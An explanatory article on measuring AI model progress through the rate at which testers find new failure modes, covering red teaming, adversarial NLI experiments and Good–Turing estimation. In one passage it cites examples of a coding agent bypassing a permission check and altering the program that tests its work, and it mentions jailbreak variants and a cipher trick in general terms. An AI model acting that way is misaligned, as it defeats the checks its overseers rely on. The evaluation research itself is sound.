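# The falling rate at which people find new AI model failures, and what it measures

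## What is a discovery rate, and why might it measure progress?

The discovery rate of an AI model's failures is the number of new kinds of failure that testers find per unit of effort, such as an hour of work or a thousand attempts. This rate often falls as testers keep working on a model, or as one model succeeds another. Some researchers take the decline as a sign that models are improving, but the rate can also fall for other reasons.

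Interest in discovery rates grew because a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule) helps people compare models only while the scores differ by more than chance. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated once the leading models score close to the best result so far and their scores can no longer be told apart statistically. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Keeping questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Scores on hard tests can rise quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported scores under 1% for the leading models when it launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

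Saturation can mean either that models have mastered a task or that the test can no longer detect their remaining weaknesses. Evaluators therefore ask how hard people must work to find a new model failure.

Several practices produce counts of the failures people find. One is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail before others do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how AI companies use both their own staff and outside specialists for this before a release, then summarise the findings in public documents called system cards.

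A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Prize contests use the same incentive. In November 2026, Google DeepMind offered $50,000 in a three-week public contest for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

In dynamic adversarial data collection, people write examples that fool a model, developers retrain the model on those examples, and people attack it again. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, presented a web platform for this. Meta AI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), that the process "cannot saturate" because people can always write new questions, but the share of those questions that fool the model can still fall towards zero. Most of the remaining information is then in how long each success takes. Kiela and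 colleagues expected the cost of collecting examples to rise as models became harder to fool. They listed this as a drawback, but a discovery rate is meant to measure that same rise.

### Failures, failure modes and rates

A *failure* is a model output or action that breaks a stated standard and that someone other than its finder has confirmed. A *failure mode* is a group of failures with the same cause or pattern, and it counts once however often it recurs. If a model miscounts the cups in fifty photographs because of one weakness in its vision, testers have found fifty failures but only one failure mode.

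The *failure rate* is the share of uses or attempts in which the model fails, whether or not anyone already knew of the failure. The *fooling rate* is the share of testers' attempts that make the model err, including repeats. Red teams usually report a very similar measure called the "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define it in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge marks as successful. The *discovery rate* is the number of new failure modes found per unit of effort, excluding repeats. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counting unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time.

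Finding a failure reveals little about how often it will recur. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* from easy questions, each of which at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. They then tested 18 models on these questions and close variants of them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every try of every variant of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%. A real failure mode can therefore occur so rarely that people easily miss or dismiss it.

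A hypothetical example shows how far the rates can diverge. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts to break an old model and 1,000 to break its successor, starting a new list of failure modes for each model. The developer also checks 10,000 ordinary requests to each.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that made the model fail | 100 | 160 |
| Fooling rate | 10% | 16% |
| New failure modes found | 25 | 8 |
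| Discovery rate per 1,000 attempts | 25 | 8 |
| Failures in 10,000 ordinary requests | 200 | 50 |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | 2% | 0.5% |

The fooling rate has gone up and the discovery rate has gone down. This could happen if the testers learned early on that the new model mishandles requests in a simple cipher, and then used that trick repeatedly. Ordinary users rarely write in cipher, so their failure rate still fell. The discovery rate could also rise as the failure rate falls. A developer might repair the one fault that causes most everyday errors, and testers who no longer keep running into it may have time to find more of the rare ones.

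### A slowing search and a better model

People often refer to the falling discovery rate without specifying which of two curves they mean. One shows the rate during a single search of an unchanged model, and the other compares the rates for successive models after equal effort.

Within a single search the rate falls because the easy finds run out. Suppose that one attempt in ten triggers a common failure mode, and that the model has 100 rare modes as well, each of which one attempt in a thousand triggers. If no attempt triggers two modes at once, the model fails in 20% of attempts. Now let *p* be the chance that an attempt triggers a given mode. The chance that the mode first appears on the attempt after the *n*th is

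*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

because that attempt must trigger the mode and all *n* earlier ones must have missed it. Adding this up over all 101 modes gives the chance that the next attempt reveals something new. It is 20% at the start, about 3.7% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.5% after 3,000. The failure rate is still 20% throughout. Nothing about the model has improved; the testers' list has just got longer. (Testers never know the true probabilities, though the pattern of finds so far allows an estimate of what remains.)

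A drop in the discovery rate from one model to the next may be a sign of progress. In the example, 1,000 attempts should turn up about 64 failure modes. If the next model has only 50 of the rare modes, each as easy to trigger as before, 1,000 attempts should turn up about 33.

Equal effort matters when comparing models, for a reason that Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate with a medical analogy. Nobody would compare the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. Comparing the failures found in a hundred hours on the old model with those found in twenty hours on the new one would be the same mistake. The count also depends on which known failures testers exclude. If they count only failure modes that no earlier model has shown, the list of exclusions grows with every release, and the count can shrink even if each model is as faulty as the last.

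The opposite mistake is to assume that a newly found failure is new to the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the failure may have been present in earlier versions, and advises evaluators to test saved copies of them. It also recommends reporting how many failures a search finds separately from how risk changes over time. In its example, evaluators run the same test on every version of a coding agent to measure how often it bypasses a permission check. That test will miss an agent that has learned to alter the program that tests its work.

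Dynamic adversarial data collection mixes the two curves because developers repair failures between rounds of the search. Meta AI described the cycle in its launch post: people find a weakness, the model trains on examples of it, and people look for other weaknesses. A count of new failure modes cannot by itself show whether the repairs worked. In the example with 101 modes, suppose the developer repairs each one perfectly as soon as a tester finds it, with no effect on the rest. If the testers go on as before, the discovery rate falls exactly as it would without repairs, because known modes do not count in either case. After 3,000 attempts, however, the failure rate is about 0.5% in the repaired model and 20% in the unrepaired one. In practice, retraining may also remove related faults that nobody has found yet, or create new ones. Testers have to retest the old failures to learn whether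 a repair held.

### The argument for the signal

The basic idea, as Kiela and colleagues state it, is that stronger models with fewer weaknesses will make fewer errors when people try to fool them. They meant an error rate, which counts repeats of the same error. For a discovery rate, the argument needs three premises.

1. A better model has fewer failures.
2. Fewer failures take longer to find.
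3. The quality of the search stays constant.

If all three hold, an improvement in the model will slow discovery. But an evaluator wants to infer an improvement from a slowdown, and that also requires that discovery would have been unlikely to slow without one.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the worth of any red-team result depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe model would have fared under the same procedure, which the attacks' success rate alone does not show. Suppose testers found an average of three new failure modes an hour in an old model, then spend an hour on its successor and find none. If finds arrive at random, a model no better than the old one would give an empty hour about 5% of the time, so the result can raise the odds that the successor is better by a factor of up to about 20. If the old rate had been one find in twenty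 hours, an empty hour would have been 95% likely even without improvement, so the same result would be almost no evidence of improvement.

The first premise depends on what "better" means. A model that uses tools, runs code or acts over many steps can fail in ways that a chat-only model cannot, and Wei and colleagues note that such systems can be attacked in more ways. A more capable model could therefore make fewer mistakes at each task and still have more failure modes in total, so it makes sense to compare two models on tasks that both can attempt and to count failures at new tasks separately.

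The second premise holds only for failures that testers had a fair chance of finding. A developer could remove fifty modes that each arise once in a billion attempts, and no team would notice. The discovery count also gives a mode that occurs once in ten attempts the same weight as one that occurs once in a thousand, so it can barely change even when users would notice a large improvement. In the example with 101 modes, repairing the common one halves the failure rate, from 20% to 10%, but the number of modes that testers find in 1,000 attempts drops only from about 64 to about 63.

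The third premise fails most visibly. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of searching for vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, and allowed each method the same number of queries. Expert testers working by hand found 12 validated vulnerabilities, fixed attack templates found 18, and an earlier automated tool found 23. Their own system, which evolves its attacks and penalises repetition, found 47, and it kept finding new ones after the other methods had levelled off. If the experts had tested the model a year after this system did, someone reading the counts naively would have concluded that the model had improved fourfold, even though it had not changed.

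A weaker search can reduce discoveries about as much as a better model can. Suppose that the next model in the worked example keeps all 101 failure modes, but the testers' favourite tricks trigger each mode half as often. The testers would find about 40 modes in 1,000 attempts, down from 64. If the tricks had worked as well as before but half the rare modes were gone, they would have found 33. It would be hard to distinguish the two cases after one round of testing.

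### Four things behind every count

It helps to split the number of discoveries that testers report into parts:

discoveries = commonness × search × recognition × reporting.

*Commonness* is the number of unlisted failure modes that a fixed number of untargeted attempts would trigger. *Search* is the factor by which skilled, targeted testing raises that number. *Recognition* is the share of triggered modes that someone notices and confirms as failures, and *reporting* is the share of those that enter the record as new. If commonness is 10, search multiplies it by 4, and testers recognise three quarters of the triggered modes and report four fifths of those as new, there will be 24 recorded discoveries. Halving any one factor would reduce that to 12. Only commonness depends on the model alone, so an evaluator who wants to interpret a fall in discoveries as progress has to hold the other factors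 constant or measure how much they changed.

Whether an output counts as a failure depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true standard for a failure from the judge that stands in for it. That judge may be a person, another model or a simple keyword search, and it is often highly imperfect. Wei and colleagues put the accuracy of their own detector at 89%, and found that checking the meaning of answers caught failures that rules about wording had missed. A team that changes detectors between testing two models will get different discovery counts even if the models behave identically.

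Reporting depends partly on where testers draw the line between failure modes. Wei and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities, including 12 novel attack patterns, so their total would be much lower if only new patterns counted as discoveries. They warn that a method can reach a high raw count by finding many variants of the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). Reporting also depends on when testers stop. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. A team that works this way records how long it took to find the first failure but has no curve for later discoveries.

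## What happened when people tried to fool successive language models?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers ran several experiments in which people tried to fool one language model after another. The models are long out of date, but the counts are fairly reliable because most of the tasks had right answers that other people could check. Most of the experiments counted every success, including repeats, so they measured how often people fooled the models, or how much effort each success took, rather than how often people found new failures.

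### Adversarial NLI

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of judging a statement against a passage of text. The passage may make the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to write statements that a model would misjudge. They ran three rounds, each with the same steps:

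1. A writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement that fitted the label but might mislead the model.
2. The writer saw how probable the model considered each label. If the model had chosen correctly, the writer tried again, until the model erred or the allowed tries ran out.
3. When the model erred, the writer suggested a reason and two other people checked the label. A third person broke any tie, and the researchers discarded examples that remained in dispute.
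4. The researchers trained a new model on the collected examples together with older data, and the next round's writers attacked that model.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left as the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement, that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

In the table, an apparent error is a statement on which the model disagreed with the writer. A verified error is an apparent error for which at least two other people confirmed the writer's label. The table gives both as shares of all the statements collected.

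| Round | Passages | Apparent errors | Verified errors | Mean tries per verified error | Mean seconds per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wikipedia | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | Wikipedia | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | Mixed | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3 | Wikipedia part only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 |

The verified error rate more than halved after the first round. It rose slightly in the third, even though the round 3 models had trained on more adversarial examples, because the researchers had changed the passages. Only about a fifth of the statements in round 3 were about Wikipedia passages. The rest were about news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to instructions and some longer texts, which the researchers added to see how the models handled other kinds of writing. On Wikipedia passages the rate kept falling, to 6.92%. The other passages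 must have had a rate of roughly 9% to bring the total to 8.60%. Someone who saw only the totals would have concluded that the models had got slightly worse.

Nie and colleagues also treat tries and time as measures of model quality, and both rose steeply from round 1 to round 2. Between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3, the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4, but the mean time fell from 355 seconds to 337, so the model had become harder to fool by the first measure and slightly easier by the second. These means work out to about 56 seconds per try in round 2 and 46 in round 3, so the writers had apparently become quicker, perhaps through practice.

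Verification mattered more as the models improved. Other people confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and about 49% in round 2. When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of its disagreements with the writer are the writer's mistakes or matters of opinion. Without verification, the measured error rate would have fallen by 44% between the first two rounds instead of 56%.

### Did the conditions stay constant?

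Nie and colleagues wrote that a lower error rate means a better model, "assuming constant annotator quality and context-difficulty". Context difficulty changed in round 3, as the Wikipedia figures show, and so did three other conditions.

Pay went up as the rounds got harder. Better pay may have made writers more persistent or attracted more skilful ones. Either would have raised the error rate, so the model may have improved by more than the figures show.

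The researchers also raised the number of tries allowed per passage and label, from five in round 1 to ten in later rounds. This can lower the error rate even if nothing else changes. Writers stop once they succeed, so the extra tries all go to cases where five have already failed. Suppose that half the cases are easy, with a 50% chance of fooling the model on each try, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. About 18.5% of all statements fool the model with a limit of five tries, and 14.0% do with a limit of ten.

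Doubling the limit can at most double the number of statements, and it cannot reduce the number of successes, so by itself it could at most halve the rate. Because the verified rate fell by 56% between the first two rounds, something else must also have changed.

The most obvious possible explanation for the falling rate is that the target changed. In round 1, writers attacked a single BERT model. In rounds 2 and 3, they attacked a group of RoBERTa models, a stronger type, and a randomly chosen member of the group answered each try. The researchers used a group so that writers could not exploit one model's quirks. But a writer who has just spotted a weakness may face a different model on the next try, which makes the search harder even if each model in the group has as many faults as the old one.

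Before either model had trained on adversarial examples, BERT answered about 87% of an ordinary NLI test correctly and RoBERTa about 91%. So part of the drop in the error rate came with a real gain in ability, but that gain came from switching to a better type of model rather than from fixing the faults that writers had found.

Training on the adversarial examples helped with some weaknesses more than others. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on separate sets of questions, each aimed at one known weakness. Adding the examples to its training raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%, but left its accuracy on negation at about 62%. The kinds of errors that writers found also changed. In a sample of the verified errors, numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of those from round 1, 32% from round 2, and far fewer from round 3. Over the same rounds, the share that depended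 on word meanings at least doubled from 13%. This sorting by type is the closest the experiment came to counting failure modes, and it suggests that writers moved on to other weaknesses once a familiar one stopped working.

### Reading, sentiment and hate speech

*Beat the AI*, a 2020 reading-comprehension experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, avoided some of these problems by having people try to fool three models of different strength. Writers read a Wikipedia passage, asked a question about it and marked the answer in the text. The model counted as fooled if its answer shared too few words with theirs. According to Kiela and colleagues, each valid success took longer against the stronger models. People also did worse at answering the questions written against those models. Questions that fool a strong model are therefore partly questions that people find hard, and as models approach human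 accuracy, it becomes less clear whether a wrong answer shows a weakness in the model or in the question.

Dynabench, the platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced, brought four such tasks together under one measure, the *validated model error rate*. This is the number of model errors that other people have confirmed, divided by all the examples submitted. Repeats of a known error count, so it is a fooling rate with a check built in. The first published figures were these:

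| Task | Validated model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| NLI | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the target models and interfaces differed. The testers also differed. The hate-speech project employed trained analysts, who received feedback throughout, while other tasks relied on crowdworkers. The rates therefore don't establish that models were worse at recognising hate speech than at judging the sentiment of a review.

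Even figures for the same task can be hard to reconcile. Dynabench started its NLI task with the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which contain about 169,000 examples and had an overall verified error rate of 9.52%. If the 170,294 examples in the table include those, only about a thousand are new. Even if all of the new ones had fooled a model, the combined rate would be about 10%, not 33%. The two papers seem to have counted different things, though their definitions are worded almost the same way.

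Comparisons within a task are safer. In the hate-speech project, the error rate fell over four rounds as developers retrained the model on what the analysts had written. The models also improved substantially on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and the last one scored 94%. However, the project had no unchanged model for comparison, and its procedure changed after the first round, when the analysts began to label the type of abuse and, for about half their entries, to write near-copies with the opposite label. It is unclear from the figures how much of the decline came from those changes.

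### Twenty rounds with a frozen model alongside

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of an NLI task, where earlier studies had run one to three. To make that many rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They also reduced the labels to two, marking whether or not the statement follows from the passage.

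The experiment had three groups of workers, and nobody could join more than one:

- The first group wrote statements without any model to fool.
- The second tried to fool a model that stayed frozen for all 20 rounds.
- The third began with the same model, but after every round the researchers retrained it on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 statements a round, or 11,000 in total. The three groups worked in parallel and at the same time of day, and each round took about 24 hours. A worker wrote ten statements about one passage, saw the model's answer after each, and earned a bonus for every statement that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. At least three people labelled each statement without seeing the writer's answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

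The fooling rate fell over time for the retrained model and stayed roughly flat for the frozen one. The frozen model's rate varied between rounds, which Wallace and colleagues attributed to differences between workers.

The contrast rules out several explanations that the earlier experiments had left open. The frozen model should have become harder to fool if workers in general had grown tired of the task or run out of things to write about ten passages, and easier to fool if they had grown more skilful. Neither happened, so most of the decline in the third group probably came from changes in the model. This is the best controlled evidence that a falling fooling rate can track a real change, because the frozen model served as a *reference model*, an unchanged model that people test alongside the new one to measure how much the testers have changed.

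The control is imperfect, though. The groups contained different people, 104 against the frozen model and 121 against the retrained one. Workers facing the retrained model also earned fewer bonuses as it improved, so some may have stopped trying as hard. The frozen group doesn't control for this, because its testers kept winning. But what the retrained group wrote suggests that its testers put more work into each attempt, even though they succeeded less often. Their statements grew grammatically more complex over the rounds, while complexity hardly changed in the other groups. The retrained group's statements were also longer on average, at 12.1 words against 10.9 for the frozen model.

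Adversarial examples took longer to write and check than ordinary ones, and cost about twice as much. A success rate per attempt does not reflect that extra work. If the researchers had plotted successes per hour, the curve for the retrained model might have fallen more steeply.

The fooling rate counted every success, even if a new worker used a trick that others had already used. The frozen model's discovery rate would almost certainly have dropped over the 20 rounds, even though its fooling rate held steady. The experiment supports using the fooling rate as a signal of improvement, but it supports the discovery rate only indirectly because nobody counted new failure modes.

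#### The independent test

A model could become harder to fool just by learning the habits of the people attacking it. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues wrote a test without using a model. Three of them and five other researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten passages, aiming for difficult but fair questions, and removed 21 whose answers proved unclear. Individual workers answered 93.2% of the rest correctly.

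They then trained a copy of the original model on each group's statements. After 20 rounds, the copy trained on statements aimed at the retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the copy trained on ordinary statements, whose accuracy must therefore have been about 79%. The ordinary statements had produced the better model for the first four rounds, so stopping then would have led to the opposite conclusion.

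This 26% compares two ways of collecting training data, not the model before and after it became harder to fool. A further test comes closer to that second comparison. The researchers took a newer model, ALBERT, which had played no part in the collection, and measured its accuracy before and after training on the statements. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 85.8% with the data aimed at the retrained model, and to 83.1% with the ordinary data. The attackers had evidently found weaknesses that more than one model shared, and training on them improved accuracy. But most of the improvement came from having thousands of examples about the right passages, whether or not the people writing them were trying to fool a model.

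#### Ten passages and one task

The gains did not extend beyond those passages. On two NLI tests with other texts, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the original model. Although people had found the retrained model harder and harder to fool over 20 rounds, its general ability to judge statements against texts had hardly changed.

The two results are consistent. Attackers could write only about ten passages, and by the last round the models had been trained on about 700 examples for each one. The fooling rate therefore measured the models' weaknesses only on passages that retraining had covered. Its decline showed progress on those passages, not progress in language understanding.

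It is unclear whether the pattern holds for other tasks. Judging one statement is a small task with two possible answers. Wallace and colleagues called for similar experiments on question answering, sentiment analysis and a larger set of texts. With essays or code, people may disagree about whether the model has failed.

### Do the rounds converge?

Kiela and colleagues expected that repeatedly attacking and repairing a model would remove its biases "in the limit", because people would keep exploiting any that remained. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this process mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* and found that progress can stall after three rounds.

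The set-up generously assumes that testers always find every error of the current model, and that developers can always train a model whose error rate on the data they are given is at most a small number *ε* (epsilon). After each round, the developers mix the original data with the errors of all earlier models, in equal shares, and train again. The final system is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

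If developers could train perfectly, so that *ε* were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would be right wherever an earlier one was wrong, so no two models would be wrong on the same input. A majority vote of the three would therefore never be wrong, because that would take at least two wrong models.

With imperfect training, the models' errors can overlap a little. To see how much, suppose that the original data already represent every case of interest. The first model errs on at most *ε* of the cases. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors. Its error rate over the whole mixture is at most *ε*, so it can err on at most 2*ε* of that half, and the two models are wrong together on at most *ε* × 2*ε* = 2*ε*² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3*ε*² for the first and third models and 6*ε*² for the second and third. The majority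 vote is therefore wrong on at most

2*ε*² + 3*ε*² + 6*ε*² = 11*ε*²

of all cases. If *ε* is 1%, three rounds reduce the error from 1% to 0.11% or less.

More rounds may not help much further, because each one reduces the share of the training data that comes from each earlier model's errors. By the tenth model, the first model's errors are only a tenth of the data, so a model could get a tenth of them wrong and still keep its overall error rate at 1%. Shirali and colleagues used this fact to construct a sequence of models in which each model meets its target, but their errors keep overlapping in one small region, and the majority vote never gets that region right. The error in such a sequence stays at or above *ε*²/8, however many rounds there are and however the developers weight the data.

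This is a worst case, so progress can stall at that level but doesn't have to. To test less contrived conditions, the researchers simulated the process with small models on a set of images and a set of NLI examples, choosing cases so that a perfect score was possible. In both, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. Runs whose early models resembled the constructed bad sequence tended to end with higher errors, which suggests that the construction reflects something that happens in practice.

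The model that Wallace and colleagues retrained, however, kept gaining accuracy well past the third round. They stopped at round 20 because performance on held-out data was beginning to level off. This does not contradict the theorem, which allows for lucky sequences, and they tested single models on ten passages rather than a vote of many models on everything. Both studies still give reason to expect the curve to flatten. When a fooling rate stops falling, the model may have reached the limits of its training method, and more rounds of the same kind may help little.

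Shirali and colleagues also found a more complex design with a lower floor, of order *ε*³. In it, developers run the three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the previous majority votes to the starting data. That takes nine rounds of human testing in a strict order.

#### When people disagree about the right answer

Mistaken or arbitrary labels cause a different problem. Shirali and colleagues considered a task in which a small share of cases have random labels, so no model can do well on them. Testers keep reporting these cases as errors and developers keep adding them to the training mixture, so if their share is larger than *ε*, they soon make up a substantial part of it. The models then learn less from the cases that have right answers.

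Unreliable labels also distort the count of failures. Suppose people's labels on 4% of cases are no better than a coin toss. Any model will appear to err on half of these, or 2% of all cases. If the model also makes real errors on another 1%, two thirds of the errors that testers find will be disputes about labels. Now suppose the developers cut the real errors by three quarters, to 0.25%. The apparent error rate falls only from 3% to 2.25%, and almost nine in ten of the remaining "errors" are disputes.

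The share of confirmed errors fell in Adversarial NLI, as one would expect if this was happening there. To guard against it, both that experiment and Wallace and colleagues' had several people check each label. In checking, Wallace and colleagues discarded about 37% of the statements aimed at the retrained model because of disagreement, spam or bad grammar. Some of those may have been real failures too subtle for people to agree on.

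#### Does the repaired model do better elsewhere?

A model trained on examples people wrote to fool it may get better only at examples of that kind. Kaushik and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a large randomised study of question answering. As Wallace and colleagues summarise it, one round of adversarial data improved accuracy on adversarially written tests but not on others. In *Beat the AI*, training on adversarial data alone made models worse at ordinary questions, but training on a mix of adversarial and ordinary data did not.

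These results weaken the case that a falling fooling rate shows general progress. If retraining mainly teaches a model to recognise questions designed to fool it, the next round's testers will succeed less often while ordinary users notice no difference. Wallace and colleagues hoped that many rounds would overcome this problem. The rounds did so on the study's ten passages, where the gains appeared on a test that nobody had written to fool a model, but they did not overcome it on other texts.

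There is also some evidence that models learn the habits of particular writers. Nie and colleagues kept all examples by a few writers out of the training data. A RoBERTa model that had never trained on adversarial data scored about 31% on both the full test and the part by those writers. After training on all three rounds, it scored 53.7% on the full test but 49.7% on the part by the unfamiliar writers. Nie and colleagues consider the difference negligible, and most of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar writers. Still, a developer who brings back the same testers after each repair will probably see the fooling rate fall a little further than it would with new testers.

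#### Can a model forget its repairs?

Kiela and colleagues raise the possibility that progress is cyclical, with testers concentrating on one weakness, developers repairing it, and the model losing something it had learned earlier. The fooling rate might then fall in every round without the model being any better at the end, because each round's testers look only for what fools the current model. To address this, Kiela and colleagues suggest scoring each new model on the examples from all previous rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

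Testing on old examples would reveal forgetting but would not prevent it. There was little forgetting in Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round's test rose from 68.7% to 71.2% and then 73.8% as data from the second and third rounds was added to its training, and its scores on ordinary NLI tests stayed about the same. Each version trained on all the earlier data, which may explain this. Three rounds may also be too few for the dilution that Shirali and colleagues describe to matter.

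### Current models and easy questions

By 2026, leading models had long been able to do these tasks, and some evaluators had returned to failures that take no ingenuity to provoke. Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, started from social media posts about elementary mistakes by newly released models. The researchers used the posts to identify 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and following a strict instruction, then wrote new questions for each. In one question, the model is shown a picture of several coffee mugs and must say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

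A question had to be easy to explain, easy for people to answer and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

The best five models had single-try accuracy of 96% to 98%, so they were fooled only 2% to 4% of the time, on questions that the researchers had chosen because models failed them. On the stricter measure of consistency, the five scored from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the 92.4% scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

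Each family has four variants with four tries each, so a model gives sixteen answers per family. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen right in only about 61% of families. The actual figure is 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. In the terms used for discovery rates, the best models have a limited number of failure modes on this test, and each one shows up on some tries but not others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and Rojas lists the most common kinds as misjudging position, direction or a path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

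This unreliability limits what a tester can conclude from one attempt. If a model miscounts the steaming mugs on one try in ten, a tester who asks once will probably see a correct answer, and a tester who asks four times still has about a 66% chance of missing the failure. The same model would look harder to fool in a project that allowed one try per question than in one that allowed ten.

The benchmark alone cannot measure how quickly people find new failures, because its questions are fixed and came from failures the researchers already knew how to provoke. High scores from later models show that these particular weaknesses have become rarer. Google DeepMind's public contest runs until 15 December 2026, and according to Rojas, entries that expose new weaknesses may shape later versions of the exam. Human testers would then again be choosing questions based on what the latest models can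 do.

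## What can the shape of a discovery curve say about failures not yet found?

Testers who log every failure and its failure mode can learn something about the modes they have missed from the pattern of repeats. When nearly every failure is of a new kind, the search has barely begun, and once most are repeats, new modes will probably be slow to appear. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch, and software engineers have borrowed their methods.

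### Two models that fail equally often

As in the earlier example with 101 failure modes, the chance that the next attempt reveals something new is a sum over all the modes. After *n* attempts it is

*U*(*n*) = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that an attempt triggers the *i*th mode, and no attempt triggers two at once. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, start from the running total instead: after *n* attempts, testers should expect to have found Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ] modes. *U*(*n*) is the amount that one more attempt adds to that total.

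Suppose Model A has 10 failure modes, and each occurs in one attempt in 100. Model B has 10,000, and each occurs in one attempt in 100,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Failures expected in 500 attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Different failure modes among them | 9.9 | 49.9 |
| Chance that the next attempt reveals a new mode | 0.07% | 9.95% |
| Failure rate after perfect repair of every mode found | 0.07% | 9.95% |

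The chance of a new find after 500 attempts is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ for A and 10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.99999⁵⁰⁰ for B. A's discovery rate has fallen by more than 99%, and B's by about 0.5%. But if nobody repairs anything, A still fails in one attempt in ten, as often as B and as often as it did at the start.

A steep fall therefore shows that the failures are concentrated in a few modes, which makes them easier to repair. Ten repairs would remove almost all of A's failures, while fifty would leave B nearly as bad as before. B's testers would need about 500,000 attempts for their discovery rate to fall as low as A's was after 500.

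Most real models presumably have both common and rare failure modes, so the curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. A mode with probability *p* contributes little to the curve once testers have made several times 1/*p* attempts. After *n* attempts, most modes much rarer than one in *n* have not yet appeared. Suppose A also had a million modes that each arise once in a billion attempts. Together they would add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and the chance of a new find after 500 attempts would be 0.17% instead of 0.07%. Yet testers would have a 61% chance of seeing none of these modes in 500 attempts, in which case their log would look just like one from the original model A.

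### Counting the failures seen once

Testers don't know the probabilities in these formulas, but they can estimate the *missing mass*, which is the probability that the next attempt reveals a failure mode not yet seen. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate:

missing mass ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of *singletons*, the failure modes that have appeared exactly once, and *n* is the number of attempts, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma codes, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details.

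If we set aside one attempt at random, the other attempts will have missed its failure only if that failure is a singleton. The share of attempts that produced singletons therefore shows how often an attempt finds something new. A failure with probability *p* per attempt appears exactly once in *n* attempts with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all failures and dividing by *n* gives Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is *U*(*n* − 1), the expected missing mass one attempt earlier. The estimate is therefore very slightly too high on average.

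Testers can use the method to tell models A and B apart without knowing their failure modes. After 500 attempts on B, they would have about 50 failures, nearly all singletons, and would estimate the missing mass at about 10%. After 500 attempts on A, they would have seen most modes about five times. In roughly seven out of ten such searches on A, they would have no singletons and would estimate the missing mass at zero.

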